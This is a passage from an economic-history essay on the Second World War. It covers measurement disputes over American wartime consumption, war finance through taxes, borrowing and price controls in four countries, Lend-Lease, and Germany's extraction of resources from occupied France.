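New cars all but vanished, and the government banned the production of other durable goods, such as refrigerators. According to *Guns and Ice Cream*, an essay on wartime planning, officials mostly allocated a few scarce materials, including steel, aluminum and rubber. Their controls left most civilian production alone, since goods and services such as shirts and haircuts need little steel. Americans bought about a fifth more clothing per head in 1943 than in 1939, while the British bought 45 percent less.

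These series exclude new houses, which count as investment in the accounts. Private investment of all kinds fell by 64 percent between 1941 and 1943. The Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Real final expenditures by U.S. residents* combines consumption with private spending on buildings and equipment. That total fell by 8 percent in 1942, when consumption alone fell by 2 percent.

### Higgs's correction

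Statisticians cannot count everything people consume, so they estimate consumer spending and divide it by a price index. If the index misses a price increase, the resulting estimate of consumption is too high.

Higgs argued that the wartime price indexes missed many price increases. Some sellers charged more than the legal price, while others kept to it but sold thinner cloth or gave worse service. Cheap versions of a product could disappear from the shops, so people had to buy an expensive version whose price had not changed. Shoppers also spent hours queuing and searching.

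He therefore replaced the official price index with a higher one by Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz. The average person spent $608 in 1941 and $785 in 1944, a rise of 29 percent, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Personal consumption expenditures per capita*. Friedman and Schwartz's index rose 37 percent over the same years. On that measure, the quantity consumed per person in 1944 was 1.29 / 1.37, or 94 percent, of its 1941 level.

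| Change, 1941 to 1944, percent | Official prices | Friedman and Schwartz's prices |
|---|---|---|
| Spending per head | +29 | +29 |
| Prices | +30 | +37 |
| Quantity per head | 0 | −6 |
| Population | +4 | +4 |
| Total quantity | +3 | −3 |

The disagreement between "consumption rose" and "consumption fell" thus comes from a difference of about 6 percent in the estimated price level.

Friedman and Schwartz's price index is an imperfect measure of consumer prices because it covers the whole net national product. Higgs acknowledged the risk of using it but thought it was still too low, because munitions prices had risen much less than civilian prices.

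Postwar data provide a partial check on the official wartime price figures. Between 1941 and 1948, the official consumer price index rose by 63 percent and Friedman and Schwartz's index by 67 percent. The totals are close, but Friedman and Schwartz put more of the rise in the war years. Tassava reports official inflation of 3.5 percent a year under the strictest controls, from April 1942 to June 1946, and an annual rate of 28 percent over the next six months. People had probably already been paying some of this later increase in hidden forms.

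Shortages by themselves do not make wartime consumption look larger than it was. If controls kept meat at 30 cents a pound and a family that wanted four pounds could find only three, the family spent 90 cents, and dividing by 30 cents gives the right quantity. The official method overstates consumption only if the family secretly paid more, say 40 cents a pound, and the statisticians counted all the money, or if the meat was worse. There clearly was unmet demand, as Americans spent about 88 percent of their after-tax income in 1941 but only about 74 percent in 1944. As in Britain, though, some of the extra saving was probably voluntary.

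### Other estimates of the price error

During the war, a committee under the economist Wesley Mitchell examined how far the official consumer price index understated prices, but did not correct for everything it found. Hugh Rockoff added corrections in 1978 and concluded that the index was between 4.8 and 7.3 percent too low in June 1946, just before price controls lapsed. He thought the true error was, if anything, larger. If the whole error was already present in 1944, consumption per head that year was 5 to 7 percent below its 1941 level, which is close to Higgs's result.

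Geofrey Mills and Rockoff later used a different method, based on the behavior of the whole economy, and found smaller errors: 2.3 percent for 1943 and 4.9 percent for 1944. Higgs considered these too small to be credible.

Simon Kuznets's price index for the whole national product was 11 percent above the official one in 1943 and 13 percent above it in 1944. Kuznets was largely correcting for the overpricing of munitions, so his correction should not apply to groceries and rent. His estimates of consumption hardly differ from the official ones. The last row of the table below applies his correction to consumption anyway, as an extreme case.

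| Consumption per head, 1941 = 100 | 1939 | 1943 | 1944 | 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuznets's consumption estimates | 90 | 99 | 101 | 106 |
| Official | 90 | 98 | 100 | 105 |
| Official, with Mills and Rockoff's price correction | 90 | 96 | 95 | 100 |
| Higgs, with Friedman and Schwartz's prices | 92 | 94 | 94 | 98 |
| Official, with Kuznets's correction for all output | 90 | 88 | 88 | 94 |

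Mills and Rockoff's correction, like Friedman and Schwartz's, comes from an index for total output, so it applies only approximately to consumption. The estimates for 1944 range from 88 to 101, but the low figure depends on a correction that mostly concerns weapons. Without that correction, the range is 94 to 101.

### Choosing a starting year

Whether consumption fell also depends on the base year. In Higgs's own figures, consumption per head in 1943 was 6 percent lower than in 1941 but 2 percent higher than in 1939. Civilians could therefore remember 1943 as an improvement on the Depression even if they were buying less than in 1941. Higgs thought they were probably better off on average during the war than in the 1930s.

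The best starting year for comparing consumption depends on the question. In 1940, 8.1 million Americans were unemployed, and in 1941 5.6 million still were. Putting them to work could provide weapons without taking anything from consumers. Rockoff (1995), in *From Plowshares to Swords*, argues that such idle resources were important to mobilization before the United States entered the war but relatively unimportant afterwards. A comparison with 1939 or 1940 therefore mixes the effects of recovery and war. Starting from 1941 better shows how much mobilization took from consumers once most of the idle resources were in use, although consumption that year was unusually high because people bought so many cars.

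### Soldiers and the newly employed

The per-head figures divide consumption by the whole population, including more than 11 million soldiers in 1944. Official consumption includes soldiers' meals, which are part of the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Personal consumption expenditures* series on food furnished to employees. That series rose from $0.5 billion in 1941 to $2.4 billion in 1944, or about 2 percent of all consumer spending that year. But the army's barracks, transport and medical care counted as war spending, so including soldiers made the average lower than civilian consumption per head.

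The civilian population fell by nearly 5 million, or about 4 percent, between 1941 and 1944. If we remove the furnished meals and assume that soldiers bought nothing for themselves, a rough calculation gives a rise of about 5 percent in official consumption per civilian. With Friedman and Schwartz's prices, it was almost unchanged. Soldiers did spend some of their pay, so with those prices consumption per civilian probably fell by between zero and the 6 percent that Higgs found for the whole population.

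Higgs accepted the arithmetic of dividing consumption by the number of civilians but found it unsettling, because it makes civilians look better off when millions of men are moved into the army, where they consume less. This is a reasonable objection to calling the result prosperity, but the number of civilians is still the right divisor for measuring what civilians gave up.

Changes in living standards also varied between groups and regions. Unemployment fell to 0.7 million in 1944, and many Black workers who had moved from the rural South found industrial jobs in the North and West. Tassava notes that living standards stagnated or fell in some places, such as parts of the rural Deep South. Higgs agreed that many of the poorest people became better off even if the average person did not.

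If wartime jobs raised consumption among people who had been out of work, then consumption among people who already had good jobs in 1941 fell by more than the average. To take invented numbers, suppose that a tenth of the population lived in families without work and consumed 60 percent of the 1941 average, and that finding work raised this to 90 percent. If average consumption fell by 6 percent, everyone else's would have fallen by about 10 percent. A mild fall in the average could therefore have been a noticeable cut for the middle class and a large gain for the poor.

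People also worked more for what they got. The average week in manufacturing lengthened from 38 hours in 1940 to 45 in 1944, and the rate of disabling injuries per hour worked rose by more than 30 percent between 1940 and 1943. Millions moved to crowded towns near war plants, where landlords facing rent controls cut back on repairs. The extra hours were welcome to people who had been out of work for years, but for most others they were a burden that consumption statistics don't measure.

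### Prices that do not measure value

Higgs also argued, more radically, that adding up wartime output at wartime prices doesn't measure anything that people wanted. In an ordinary market, people who pay twice as much for a shirt as for a book presumably value another shirt about twice as highly, so economists have a reason to add up shirts and books at their prices. But during the war, the government fixed prices, rationed goods, banned some products and bought the weapons itself.

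He also argued that weapons at best protect the economy and are not part of what it provides, so he subtracted all military spending from output. The remainder fell by 14 percent between 1941 and 1943 and rose by 27 percent between 1945 and 1946, whereas ordinary GNP peaked in 1944 and fell when the war ended. Kuznets took a middle position. He normally counted only goods that served consumers or added to useful capital, but he thought that in a struggle for survival, winning the war was at least as important a purpose as individual welfare.

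Higgs was right to leave weapons out of a study of living standards, but a measure of how much production a government can redirect has to include them, because they used labor and steel that could have made other things. Higgs replied that production cannot be added up without meaningful prices either. He had a point about total output, since estimates of its growth between 1939 and 1944 vary widely, from 36 percent in Kuznets's revised figures to 72 percent in one Commerce Department series and 93 percent in a later one. Kuznets's figure is lower partly because he left out soldiers' pay and upkeep.

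The objection is much weaker for consumption. Most food, clothing and services existed before, during and after the war, so statisticians could compare them across those years more easily than they could compare a bomber with a car. If a bomber was worth less than the government paid for it, both the growth of output and the military burden were smaller than they appear, but consumers had the same amount of food.

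### The largest plausible cut

Applying Kuznets's correction in full to consumer goods, which is the extreme case, puts consumption per head in 1943 and 1944 about 12 percent below its 1941 level and 3 percent below its 1939 level. A fall of 2 to 6 percent from 1941 to 1943 is more likely, and the fall per civilian was smaller still. These estimates do not account for longer working hours, queues or reduced choice.

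British consumption per head fell by 18 percent between 1939 and 1943, before correction for the same hidden price increases. Soviet household consumption per worker fell by about two-fifths between 1940 and 1943, from an already low level.

American consumers lost less than Soviet consumers mainly because output grew by more than half between 1940 and 1944, and because most of the remaining cuts fell on investment. On Higgs's figures, non-war output fell by 14 percent between 1941 and 1943, yet total consumption was unchanged when adjusted using official prices and about 4 percent lower using Friedman and Schwartz's price estimates. Within consumption, the largest cuts fell on durable goods, but families could keep driving the cars they had bought before 1942. Soviet families bought few durable goods before the war, so their cuts fell on food.

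## Taxes, borrowing and price controls

War work in all four countries paid wages but put no extra goods in the shops, as Keynes had foreseen for Britain. A government can get steel and labor by outbidding other buyers, but prices then rise steeply. The four governments therefore used taxes and borrowing to take spending power from civilians, and fixed prices to limit how far the remaining spending power could push them up.

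### Who bears the cost

A tank built in 1943 uses steel and labor in 1943, and no method of finance can postpone that use. *The Economic Costs of Containing a Pandemic* (2020) restates this argument from Paul Samuelson's textbook *Economics*. Taxpayers consume less if the government pays with taxes, and bond buyers consume less if it borrows from them. Unlike taxpayers, bondholders then have a claim on the government, but repaying them moves money between citizens without using up the country's resources.

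The argument assumes that citizens buy the debt and that the borrowing does not displace private investment. Britain in 1941 met neither condition fully. It was cutting investment, selling assets and borrowing abroad, so later generations inherited worn-out capital and foreign debts. They would have inherited both even if the Treasury had raised all its domestic money through taxes.

*Fiscal Planning for Total War*, an American study, worked out how much civilians had to leave unspent to keep total spending in balance. The amount had to roughly equal government spending, excluding items such as pensions and interest that use up no labor or materials. Taxes, voluntary saving and Keynes's deferred pay all counted toward it.

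A government can also create money. Rockoff explains in *America's Economic Way of War* how this worked in the United States. The Treasury sold bonds to the public, and the Federal Reserve, the central bank, bought some of them with money it created. Banks could then use the new deposits to make loans or buy more bonds. If banks keep reserves of 10 percent of deposits and the public holds cash worth 5 percent of deposits, banks can create six more dollars for every dollar the central bank creates.

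The effect on prices depends on how quickly people spend the money. In annual percentage changes,

money + velocity = prices + output,

where velocity is the number of times the average dollar changes hands in a year. Suppose the government increases the money supply by 20 percent while output grows by 5 percent. If velocity stays the same, prices rise by 15 percent, and everyone who holds money loses purchasing power, as if they had paid a tax. But if rationing leaves people with money they cannot spend and velocity falls by 10 percent, prices rise by only 5 percent. People with idle cash have in effect lent it to the government without interest. Price controls and rationing therefore let a government create more money for a given rise in official prices.

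Rockoff adds conscription to the list of ways to pay for a war. A conscript pays a hidden tax equal to the difference between army pay and the pay that would have attracted enough volunteers. Public accounts omit this tax, so the military burden at current prices understates the cost of a conscript army.

### How the four governments paid

| | United States | Britain | Soviet Union | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
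| Spending met from taxes and other revenue, percent | 30 | about 25 (1941) | about 90 | about 50 |
| From borrowing, percent | 46 | – | about 4 | about 50, with new money |
| From new money, percent | 10 | – | about 5 | (see above) |
| Basic and top income tax rates, percent | 23 and 94 | 50 and 97.5 | – | – |
| People liable for income tax | 4 million in 1939, 43 million in 1945 | over 2 million added in 1941 | all adults, for the war tax | – |
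| Official inflation | 3.5 percent a year, 1942–46 | 2 or 3 percent a year after 1942 | prices in state shops at least doubled | – |

The first row makes the American and British governments look more reluctant to tax than they were. The American shares come from Hall and Sargent's *Financing Big US Federal Expenditures Surges*, which uses the average of the five years before the war as a baseline and counts only the excess. On that basis the war cost the United States 118 percent of one year's GDP. About 14 percent of that cost is not covered by the shares in the table. Most of it was met by growth and inflation, which made the existing debt smaller relative to GDP. Tassava reports a higher tax share of 45 percent, or $136.8 billion of a total cost of $304 billion, probably because that figure includes revenue the government would have collected anyway.

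The British figure is a rough estimate. It compares the nearly £1,000 million of extra tax that Wood expected in 1941 with war spending of about £4,000 million a year. The Soviet and German figures compare all revenue with all government spending, so 45 percent is the better American figure to compare with the German one. German revenue also included payments from occupied countries.

The biggest change to the American income tax during the war was in how many people paid it. Before the war, only a prosperous minority did. By the end, people with incomes as low as $500 a year paid it, and employers deducted it from each paycheck instead of leaving workers to pay a lump sum later. Withholding made it practical to collect the tax from tens of millions of people. It also took the money before they could spend it, which helped restrain demand. Federal revenue rose from about 8 percent of GDP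 in 1941 to over 20 percent in 1945.

Even so, federal debt grew from $41 billion in September 1939 to $278 billion in December 1945. According to Hall and Sargent, private American investors, including banks, took about four-fifths of the increase. The Treasury and the Federal Reserve kept interest rates fixed, so investors saw little risk in buying long-term bonds. The Federal Reserve bought mainly short-term debt. Hall and Sargent's 10 percent figure for new money includes only money the Federal Reserve created. They counted banks' bond purchases as borrowing, even when banks created deposits to make them and so added to the money supply.

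Celebrities promoted war bonds, and 85 million Americans had bought them by 1946. The bonds paid 2.9 percent a year if held for ten years. Tassava notes that prices rose faster than this, so savers who had given up consumption during the war could not recover all of it later.

### Germany's noiseless borrowing

The German government avoided public bond drives. According to *Der Ursprung der geräuschlosen Kriegsfinanzierung im „Dritten Reich" 1935–1939* (2020), a study of this policy's origins, Nazi leaders could not agree on raising taxes that were already high, so taxes covered a shrinking share of spending even before the war. The government financed part of its rearmament with mefo bills, IOUs in the name of a shell company, which kept the debt out of the published budget.

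During the war the German government used what was called "noiseless" finance. Workers who could not spend their wages put them in savings banks, and the banks lent the deposits to the state. The government could therefore borrow people's savings without asking them to support the war in a campaign that might fail publicly. From 1943 taxes and occupation payments fell further behind spending, and the government relied more heavily on debt and money creation.

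This method makes it easy to underestimate how much of the war's cost ordinary Germans bore. Tooze, in *Chartbook 186 solicitous dictatorship*, summarizes the historian Götz Aly's claim that they bore only 10 percent of the cost of Hitler's wars, that businesses and richer Germans bore 20 percent, and that the other 70 percent came from plundering Jews and occupied countries. But people who left their wages in a savings bank because the shops were empty went without goods, even though they paid no extra tax.

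Harrison's two measures of mobilization also make it hard to accept 70 percent as a share of real resources. They imply that net imports supplied only about a fifth of the resources Germany used for the war in 1943. That fifth excludes the work of foreign forced laborers inside Germany. It also excludes property taken from German and Austrian Jews, but those seizures gave the state money without increasing output.

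### Soviet taxes, bonds and market prices

The Soviet state owned the factories and most of the shops, so it could collect money by raising prices. Its main source of income was the turnover tax, a sales tax built into the price of consumer goods. In *Financing Soviet Economic Development*, Holzman (1955) explains why the government preferred taxes on goods. Workers noticed a cut in pay more than a rise in prices, so taxing goods preserved the wage differences that drew people into skilled or unpleasant jobs. It was also easier to collect from a limited number of enterprises than from tens of millions of households.

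The war weakened this system because factories made fewer consumer goods to tax. The turnover tax fell from 73 percent of budget revenue to 50 percent by the end of 1941. HSE University's *Financial Front*, an account of archival work by the historian Oleg Khlevnyuk, reports that the emergency measures that replaced this lost revenue raised 433 billion rubles between mid-1941 and mid-1945, slightly more than the traditional sources did. Of this, 163 billion came from households and 147 billion from higher prices and charges.

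Taxes, including a war tax on everyone aged 18 or over, made up just over half of the money raised from households. War loans, some of them compulsory, brought in more than a fifth, and "donations" to defense funds about a sixth. The government also confiscated the money it owed workers for unused vacation.

The table's Soviet figures follow from the budget totals for the four years, when the government took in about 850 billion rubles and spent about 900 billion. War loans made up about 35 billion of the revenue, and the government covered most of the shortfall by issuing money. Borrowing was a small share partly because the state could take so much without promising to repay it.

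People could still spend spare cash at city markets, where farmers set their own prices. HSE University puts market prices at 7.5 times their 1940 level in 1942, 13 times in 1943 and 10 times in 1944. A loaf of rye bread in Moscow cost 150 to 200 rubles in late 1942, according to Nuremberg.media's *Abolition of War Tax Transition of Economy to a Peacetime Budget* (2021). A monthly wage of 600 rubles would have bought three or four loaves. Collective farmers paid a war tax of 150 to 600 rubles a year. Those with food to sell in Moscow could cover the tax by selling a few loaves, but most farmers had little to spare.

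In September 1943 the finance ministry told Stalin that it could not raise taxes further because household budgets were already under such pressure. In December 1947 the government exchanged old rubles for new ones at ten to one, and household cash fell to 4 billion rubles. Savings deposits got a better rate, but people who had kept their unspent wages at home lost most of that money.

### American price control in stages

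The United States controlled selected prices before it imposed a general freeze. Between December 1940 and December 1941, producer prices rose 17 percent and consumer prices 10 percent, according to *The Two-Price System* (Higgs 2009). An agency created in April 1941 responded by setting maximum prices for particular industrial goods or persuading producers to accept them voluntarily. MR Online, the website of a socialist magazine, recounts that this industry-by-industry approach became unworkable as military orders grew. The agency also had no statutory basis until January 1942, when Congress passed the Emergency Price Control Act, which established the Office of Price Administration (OPA).

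In April 1942 the OPA issued the General Maximum Price Regulation, known as "General Max". From May 15, sellers of most consumer goods could not charge more than their highest March price. The rule was quick to write because officials did not have to work out a proper price for each good. But it froze whatever prices happened to exist, and costs kept rising. In July another agency limited wage increases to about 15 percent above January 1941 levels.

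Milner, in *Apparel Price Control during World War II*, finds that as cloth and labor became more expensive under the price freeze, makers of cheap dresses and coats struggled to continue and production shifted to costlier styles. Milner attributes the shortage of cheap clothes to the controls, though some contemporaries thought that women's tastes had changed. On Milner's account, a rule meant to protect poorer shoppers removed some of the goods they bought.

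Prices continued to creep up under General Max because officials granted exceptions. In April 1943 President Roosevelt ordered them to "hold the line" and allow almost no further increases in wages or in prices that affected the cost of living. He wanted them to "stop trying to find justifications for not holding it". The order removed much of their discretion.

Rationing supported the ceilings. If the legal price of meat is too low to balance supply and demand, the first people in the queue can buy it all. Ration points, which worked much as they did in Britain, limited how much each person could buy.

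### Whether the controls worked

Rockoff's inflation rates are the simplest evidence in favor of controls. Consumer prices rose at an annual rate of 10.3 percent in the six months before April 1942, and then by 3.5 percent a year until June 1946, even though buyers had far more money to spend in the later period. The official index missed some price increases. But even if it was 7.3 percent too low by June 1946, the top of Rockoff's range, and the whole error arose after April 1942, inflation under controls would have been about 5 percent a year, or about half the earlier rate.

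Evasion was widespread. An article from the Independent Institute, a free-market research group, reports that the authorities charged one in fifteen businesses with illicit transactions and warned one in five. The OPA had between 2,000 and 5,000 investigators at various times, plus thousands of volunteers, so the charges and warnings could reflect energetic policing as well as widespread cheating. Rockoff warns that any estimate of the black market has a wide margin of error, but considers it telling that sellers managed to cheat on quality even with fuel oil, coal and gasoline, which are hard to disguise.

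*Compliance with Price Controls in the United States and the United Kingdom* (1987) finds that Britain had less evasion than the United States and, after considering several explanations, attributes this to the British government's close regulation of production. The government controlled every stage, allowed fewer varieties of each product and devoted relatively more resources to enforcement. An inspector can check the price of a Utility coat with a fixed specification much more easily than that of a new style. Effective price control may therefore require a government to regulate production closely as well.

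The economist John Kenneth Galbraith, who ran the OPA's price division early in the war, defended controls in *A Theory of Price Control* (1952). He argued that they were easier to enforce than textbooks implied, because in many industries a few large firms already set prices instead of taking them from a competitive market. Wages that people could not spend immediately still gave them a reason to work, as long as they trusted that the money would buy something later. An essay in Phenomenal World (2022) draws on Galbraith's observation that most wartime governments had comprehensive controls. This is weak evidence that controls worked, but it suggests that few governments thought taxes alone would be enough.

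Milton Friedman objected that inflation comes from creating too much money, so price controls treat a symptom. They also prevent prices from showing which goods are scarce, while the extra money remains. Higgs similarly argued in the Independent Institute's *A Bogus Example of Controlling Inflation with Price Controls* that controls failed to stop the rise in prices caused by wartime money creation. Rockoff adds the political objection that controls can hide how much the government is taking, because shoppers who cannot find meat may blame profiteers or the enemy.

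Friedman was right that price controls left the money in existence, and prices jumped when the controls ended in 1946. But delaying spending was still valuable because it let the government buy weapons when it needed them most, and much of the postponed demand arrived when factories could again make cars and refrigerators. This argument depends on the war being short. In a long war, people would have accumulated more and more money they could not spend, and would have had less reason to earn it.

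### Higher taxes or more debt

Someone must give up goods during the war whether the government taxes or borrows, but the choice can affect how much the economy produces. A high income tax, for example, gives people less reason to work an extra shift. Ohanian (1997), in *The Macroeconomic Effects of War Finance in the United States*, compared the Second World War, which the government financed mainly with debt, with the Korean War, which it financed almost entirely with taxes. He used an economic model to simulate each war with the other's policy, and found that output and welfare would have been much lower if the government had financed the Second World War the way it financed the Korean War.

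The size of the gap depends on how strongly people respond to taxes, but the reasoning is simple. As a rule of thumb, the damage from a tax grows with the square of its rate, so one very high rate does more harm than a moderate rate for longer. Suppose a government normally taxes income at 10 percent and fights a four-year war. It could tax at 40 percent during the war and 10 percent for the next sixteen years. Or it could borrow and charge 16 percent for all twenty. Ignoring interest and growth, the two plans raise the same revenue, but the damage is

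4 × 40² + 16 × 10² = 8,000 in the first case and 20 × 16² = 5,120 in the second.

Spreading the tax, which economists call tax smoothing, reduces the damage by about a third. This suggests that American reliance on debt helped mobilization by keeping wartime tax rates lower than they would otherwise have been.

Cooley and Ohanian (1997), in *Postwar British Economic Growth and the Legacy of Keynes*, make the same case against British policy. Britain taxed capital income at a much higher rate than the United States did during the war and for much of the period after it. In their models, this policy did much more harm than tax smoothing would have, and they argue that it contributed to Britain's poor economic performance in the first years after the war.

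These models probably overstate how much higher taxes would have reduced wartime work. Millions of people were in uniform and could not work less, and patriotism kept others at their jobs. Fairness is another reason to prefer taxes. Rockoff explains that economists in the First World War worried that debt burdened soldiers twice, first through their service and then through the taxes they paid to repay bondholders who had stayed at home.

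## Lend-Lease and the exploitation of occupied countries

Besides taxing and borrowing at home, a government at war can get goods from abroad. Britain, the Soviet Union and Germany each received more from abroad than they sent, so they used more for the war than they took from their own output. The United States used less than it took from its own output because it supplied its allies.

| Net imports, percent of national income | 1939 | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
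|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 8 | 17 | 14 | 11 | 10 | 9 |
| Germany | 1 | 7 | 12 | 17 | 16 | – |
| Soviet Union, 1988 estimate | – | – | – | 9 | 18 | 17 |
| Soviet Union, 1998 estimate | – | 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| United States | −1 | −2 | −2 | −4 | −6 | −6 |

All but one of these rows come from Harrison's 1988 article. Its text dates the British peak to 1941, but its tables show it in 1940. The article found the three importers' dependence on imports strikingly similar, at about a sixth of national income each. The 1998 Soviet estimate, from Harrison's later chapter, uses better data and measures imports against GNP. It is well below the British and German peaks.

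American GDP in 1943 was about four times Britain's and more than four times the Soviet Union's, so the American share, though only 6 percent of American output, was worth roughly a quarter of either ally's output.

### Britain before and after Lend-Lease

Britain relied on foreign supplies most heavily in 1940, before Lend-Lease existed. The share of its net output going to war rose by 32 percentage points that year, and about 9 of those points came from abroad. Britain paid for these supplies by selling assets, borrowing and using income from its overseas investments. Broadberry and Harrison, in *The Economics of the Second World War*, summarize the historian David Edgerton's explanation that Britain could mobilize quickly because it was rich, controlled the sea routes and could import a great deal while exporting very little.

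By the end of 1940 Britain was running out of dollars. The Lend-Lease Act of March 1941 let the American president order goods with public money and transfer them to any country whose defense he considered vital to that of the United States. The recipient did not pay on delivery, and the two governments settled the terms later. Britain also provided American forces with bases, supplies and services. Lend-Lease totaled about $50 billion, with more than half going to Britain and its empire and about a fifth to the Soviet Union. Harrison puts the program at about 15 percent of American military spending.

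Lend-Lease supplied food, fuel, metals and machinery as well as weapons, and it let the Allies specialize. By 1944 almost 40 percent of Britain's armaments came from overseas, although its net imports were only 9 percent of national income. Britain could therefore keep more people in uniform than its own factories could have equipped. Over the whole war, its net imports were worth about a year of prewar national income.

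### How much the Soviet Union depended on aid

Historians have long disputed whether Lend-Lease was decisive on the eastern front. Nikolai Voznesensky, the Soviet planning chief, wrote soon after the war that Allied deliveries had equaled only about 4 percent of Soviet industrial output. But Nikita Khrushchev recalled in his memoirs that Stalin had privately said the Soviet Union could not have won without American help.

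The timing of the imports supports Voznesensky's view. In 1942, when the Red Army stopped the German advance at Stalingrad, net imports were 5 percent of GNP and covered about 8 percent of war spending. The Soviet Union also made most of its own weapons. Harrison estimates that foreign sources supplied up to a fifth of its tanks in 1942 and up to a quarter of its aircraft in late 1943, and that it could meet its own needs for guns and shells throughout.

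But a share of output can understate the value of goods that the Soviet Union could hardly make for itself. American trucks, tractors and canned food gave the Red Army what Harrison calls decisive mobility in pursuing the Germans westward. Much of the high-octane fuel for Soviet aircraft came from abroad. Aircraft engines also required aluminum, which extra steel or labor could not replace. The Soviet Union imported roughly as much aluminum as its own smelters produced during the war, after the invasion had shut down most of their capacity.

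The work of the economist Mançur Olson, which Broadberry and Harrison also describe, raises a general objection to arguments of this kind. Olson studied why blockades and bombing so rarely brought an economy down. He concluded that no particular good is essential, because a country can usually meet its essential uses in several ways. Soviet factories, for example, could have built more trucks by building fewer tanks. This is a good reason to doubt that any one item on the list was indispensable, but a weaker reason to dismiss the aid as a whole, because every substitute would have used labor and materials that were already scarce.

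The national accounts allow a rough estimate of that cost. In 1943, war spending left about 1,600 rubles per worker for everything else, counting imports. Without imports, the same war spending would have left only about 1,260 rubles, less than the 1,340 of 1942, the worst year of hunger. Keeping the figure at 1,600 without imports would have meant cutting war spending by a sixth while fighting an enemy with a larger economy.

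Harrison calls the buildup of aid in 1943 a necessary condition for the Soviet counteroffensive, because the recovery of domestic output was not enough on its own. He estimates that the share of the working population that the war effort needed at home fell from 52 percent in 1942 to 42 percent in 1943, partly because imports replaced domestic work. Aid also helped the budget, because the Soviet government charged domestic prices for goods it had received free. In 1944 it recorded 37 billion rubles of revenue from Lend-Lease, about 14 percent of the total.

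Lend-Lease therefore probably contributed little to Soviet survival in 1941 and more to the speed of the advance from 1943 on. Its effect in 1942 is less clear. Imports were small that year, but they equaled about a tenth of what was left for civilians and investment, and the economy may have been close to collapse.

### How Germany made its conquests pay

Germany had no ally able to supply it on this scale, so it took goods from the countries it occupied. *Paying for Hitler's War*, by Scherner and White, describes similar methods across the continent. The army first looted weapons, stocks and valuables. The occupation authorities then arranged a steadier flow of goods, mostly by buying them with the occupied country's own money.

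Germany took more from France than from any other occupied country. *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II* (Occhino, Oosterlinck and White, 2006) explains that German troops arrived in 1940 with a special currency that they could spend in France but not at home. The Banque de France, the central bank, had to exchange it for francs and charge the cost to the French government.

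The armistice also obliged France to pay for its own occupation. Germany set the charge at 400 million francs a day, far above what the occupying army cost. Over a year this came to about a third of France's 1939 GDP. The head of the German economic delegation, Hans Hemmen, told the French negotiators that with this money "the Germans will be able to buy the whole of France". The Banque de France credited the money, most of it newly created, to a German account, and German agencies spent it on French goods.

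At first Germany could not spend all the money it charged France for the occupation. Unspent credits piled up, and in May 1941 Germany lowered the charge to 300 million francs a day, partly in return for French-owned shares in Polish and Balkan firms. After the campaign in the Soviet Union turned into a long war, German spending soon emptied the account. In December 1942 Germany raised the charge to 500 million francs a day.

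Germany also obtained goods from occupied countries through trade. Under a clearing agreement, exporters and importers in two countries each deal with their own central bank, and only the balance between the countries remains to be settled. Suppose a French factory sold a machine to a German buyer for 200,000 francs. The buyer paid 10,000 marks into an account in Berlin, and the Banque de France paid the factory in francs. France now had a claim of 10,000 marks, which it could use only to buy German goods. Germany supplied few, so the claims accumulated. By the end of 1943, Germany owed France 118.8 billion francs.

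The exchange rate made these purchases even cheaper. Germany fixed the mark at 20 francs, which the historian Alan Milward estimated was about 50 percent too high. A machine that cost a German buyer 10,000 marks at this rate would have cost 15,000 at a rate of a little over 13 francs.

The French government in Vichy kept control of economic policy and had to find the money. Like the warring governments, it froze wages, controlled prices and rationed goods, and then sold bonds to draw the newly created francs back out of circulation. By the end of 1943, short-term government bonds made up 90 percent of French banks' portfolios, up from a third in 1938. Over the four years, taxes covered 30 percent of all government spending, borrowing 36 percent and new money 34 percent.

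Vichy officials feared inflation, and they believed that direct German administration would be worse. According to *Currying Maximum Favor*, a *Wilson Quarterly* summary of later work by the same economists, French leaders also gave Germany more money and labor than the armistice required, because in 1941 they expected Britain to surrender soon and wanted a better place for France in a German-run Europe.

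### What France lost

| French payments to Germany | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billion francs | 82 | 144 | 157 | 274 | 206 |
| Percent of French GDP | 20 | 37 | 37 | 56 | 28 |

The totals include trade credits as well as occupation charges, and Germany occupied France for only part of 1940 and 1944. In real terms, the payments added up to 111 percent of France's 1939 GDP. The indemnity France paid after losing the war of 1870–71 was 25 percent of a year's GDP. The reparations set for Germany after the First World War were 83 percent, and Germany defaulted on them.

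The 56 percent figure for 1943 probably overstates the share of France's actual output that Germany took. By Harrison's figures, French output that year was 45 percent below its 1939 level. If Germany had taken 56 percent of the remainder, the French would have been living on about a quarter of their prewar output, less than was left for non-war uses in the Soviet Union in 1942. Occhino and colleagues warn that official GDP misses a large black market. Hidden production was also substantial in the Netherlands, where it made up 20 to 25 percent of farm output, according to research that Scherner and White cite.

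The recorded payments exclude goods that Germany seized without compensation. Milward valued these goods at 154 billion francs in 1938 prices, which would add about a third to the recorded total.

Occhino and colleagues used a model of economic growth to estimate the burden of the payments on French households. They found it was equivalent to consuming 16 percent less for twenty years. This estimate excludes the workers Germany drafted and the effects of wage and price controls. *How Much Can a Victor Force the Vanquished to Pay?* (Occhino, Oosterlinck and White 2008), the published version of the study, describes its estimates as lower bounds.

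### Why the east yielded so little

*Does Conquest Pay?* (Liberman 1996) compares several modern occupations. As Harrison reports its results, Germany extracted 30 to 40 percent of the wartime output of France, the Netherlands and Norway, and a similar share from the industrial Czech lands. It got far less from the poor farming regions of eastern Europe, and almost nothing from some of them. French payments from 1940 to 1944 came to 35 percent of French GDP over those years, in the middle of Liberman's range.

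France alone supplied Germany with as much food as all of the occupied Soviet territory, and more industrial materials. The Soviet territory had one and a half times as many people as France, and before the war it had produced nearly three-quarters as much. German leaders had expected to get more from the east. They invaded it partly to secure food and raw materials, while the occupation of France was a by-product of the war.

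Liberman argues that a ruthless occupier can exploit even a modern, patriotic industrial society by repressing opposition and forcing people to collaborate. France had a central bank, a tax administration and large firms, and Germany could give orders to the few thousand people who ran them. In the east, production was scattered over millions of small farms whose owners had little to spare. Germany also treated the two regions differently. The historian Hein Klemann, whose findings appear in Broadberry and Harrison's book, stresses that continuous fighting and Nazi racism destroyed much of what Germany might have used in Poland and the Soviet Union.

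Industrial capacity alone did not ensure that Germany received a large share of an occupied country's output. Denmark delivered only about a tenth of its industrial production to Germany, while France and the Netherlands delivered a third to a half. Scherner and White attribute such differences among the richer occupied countries to politics.

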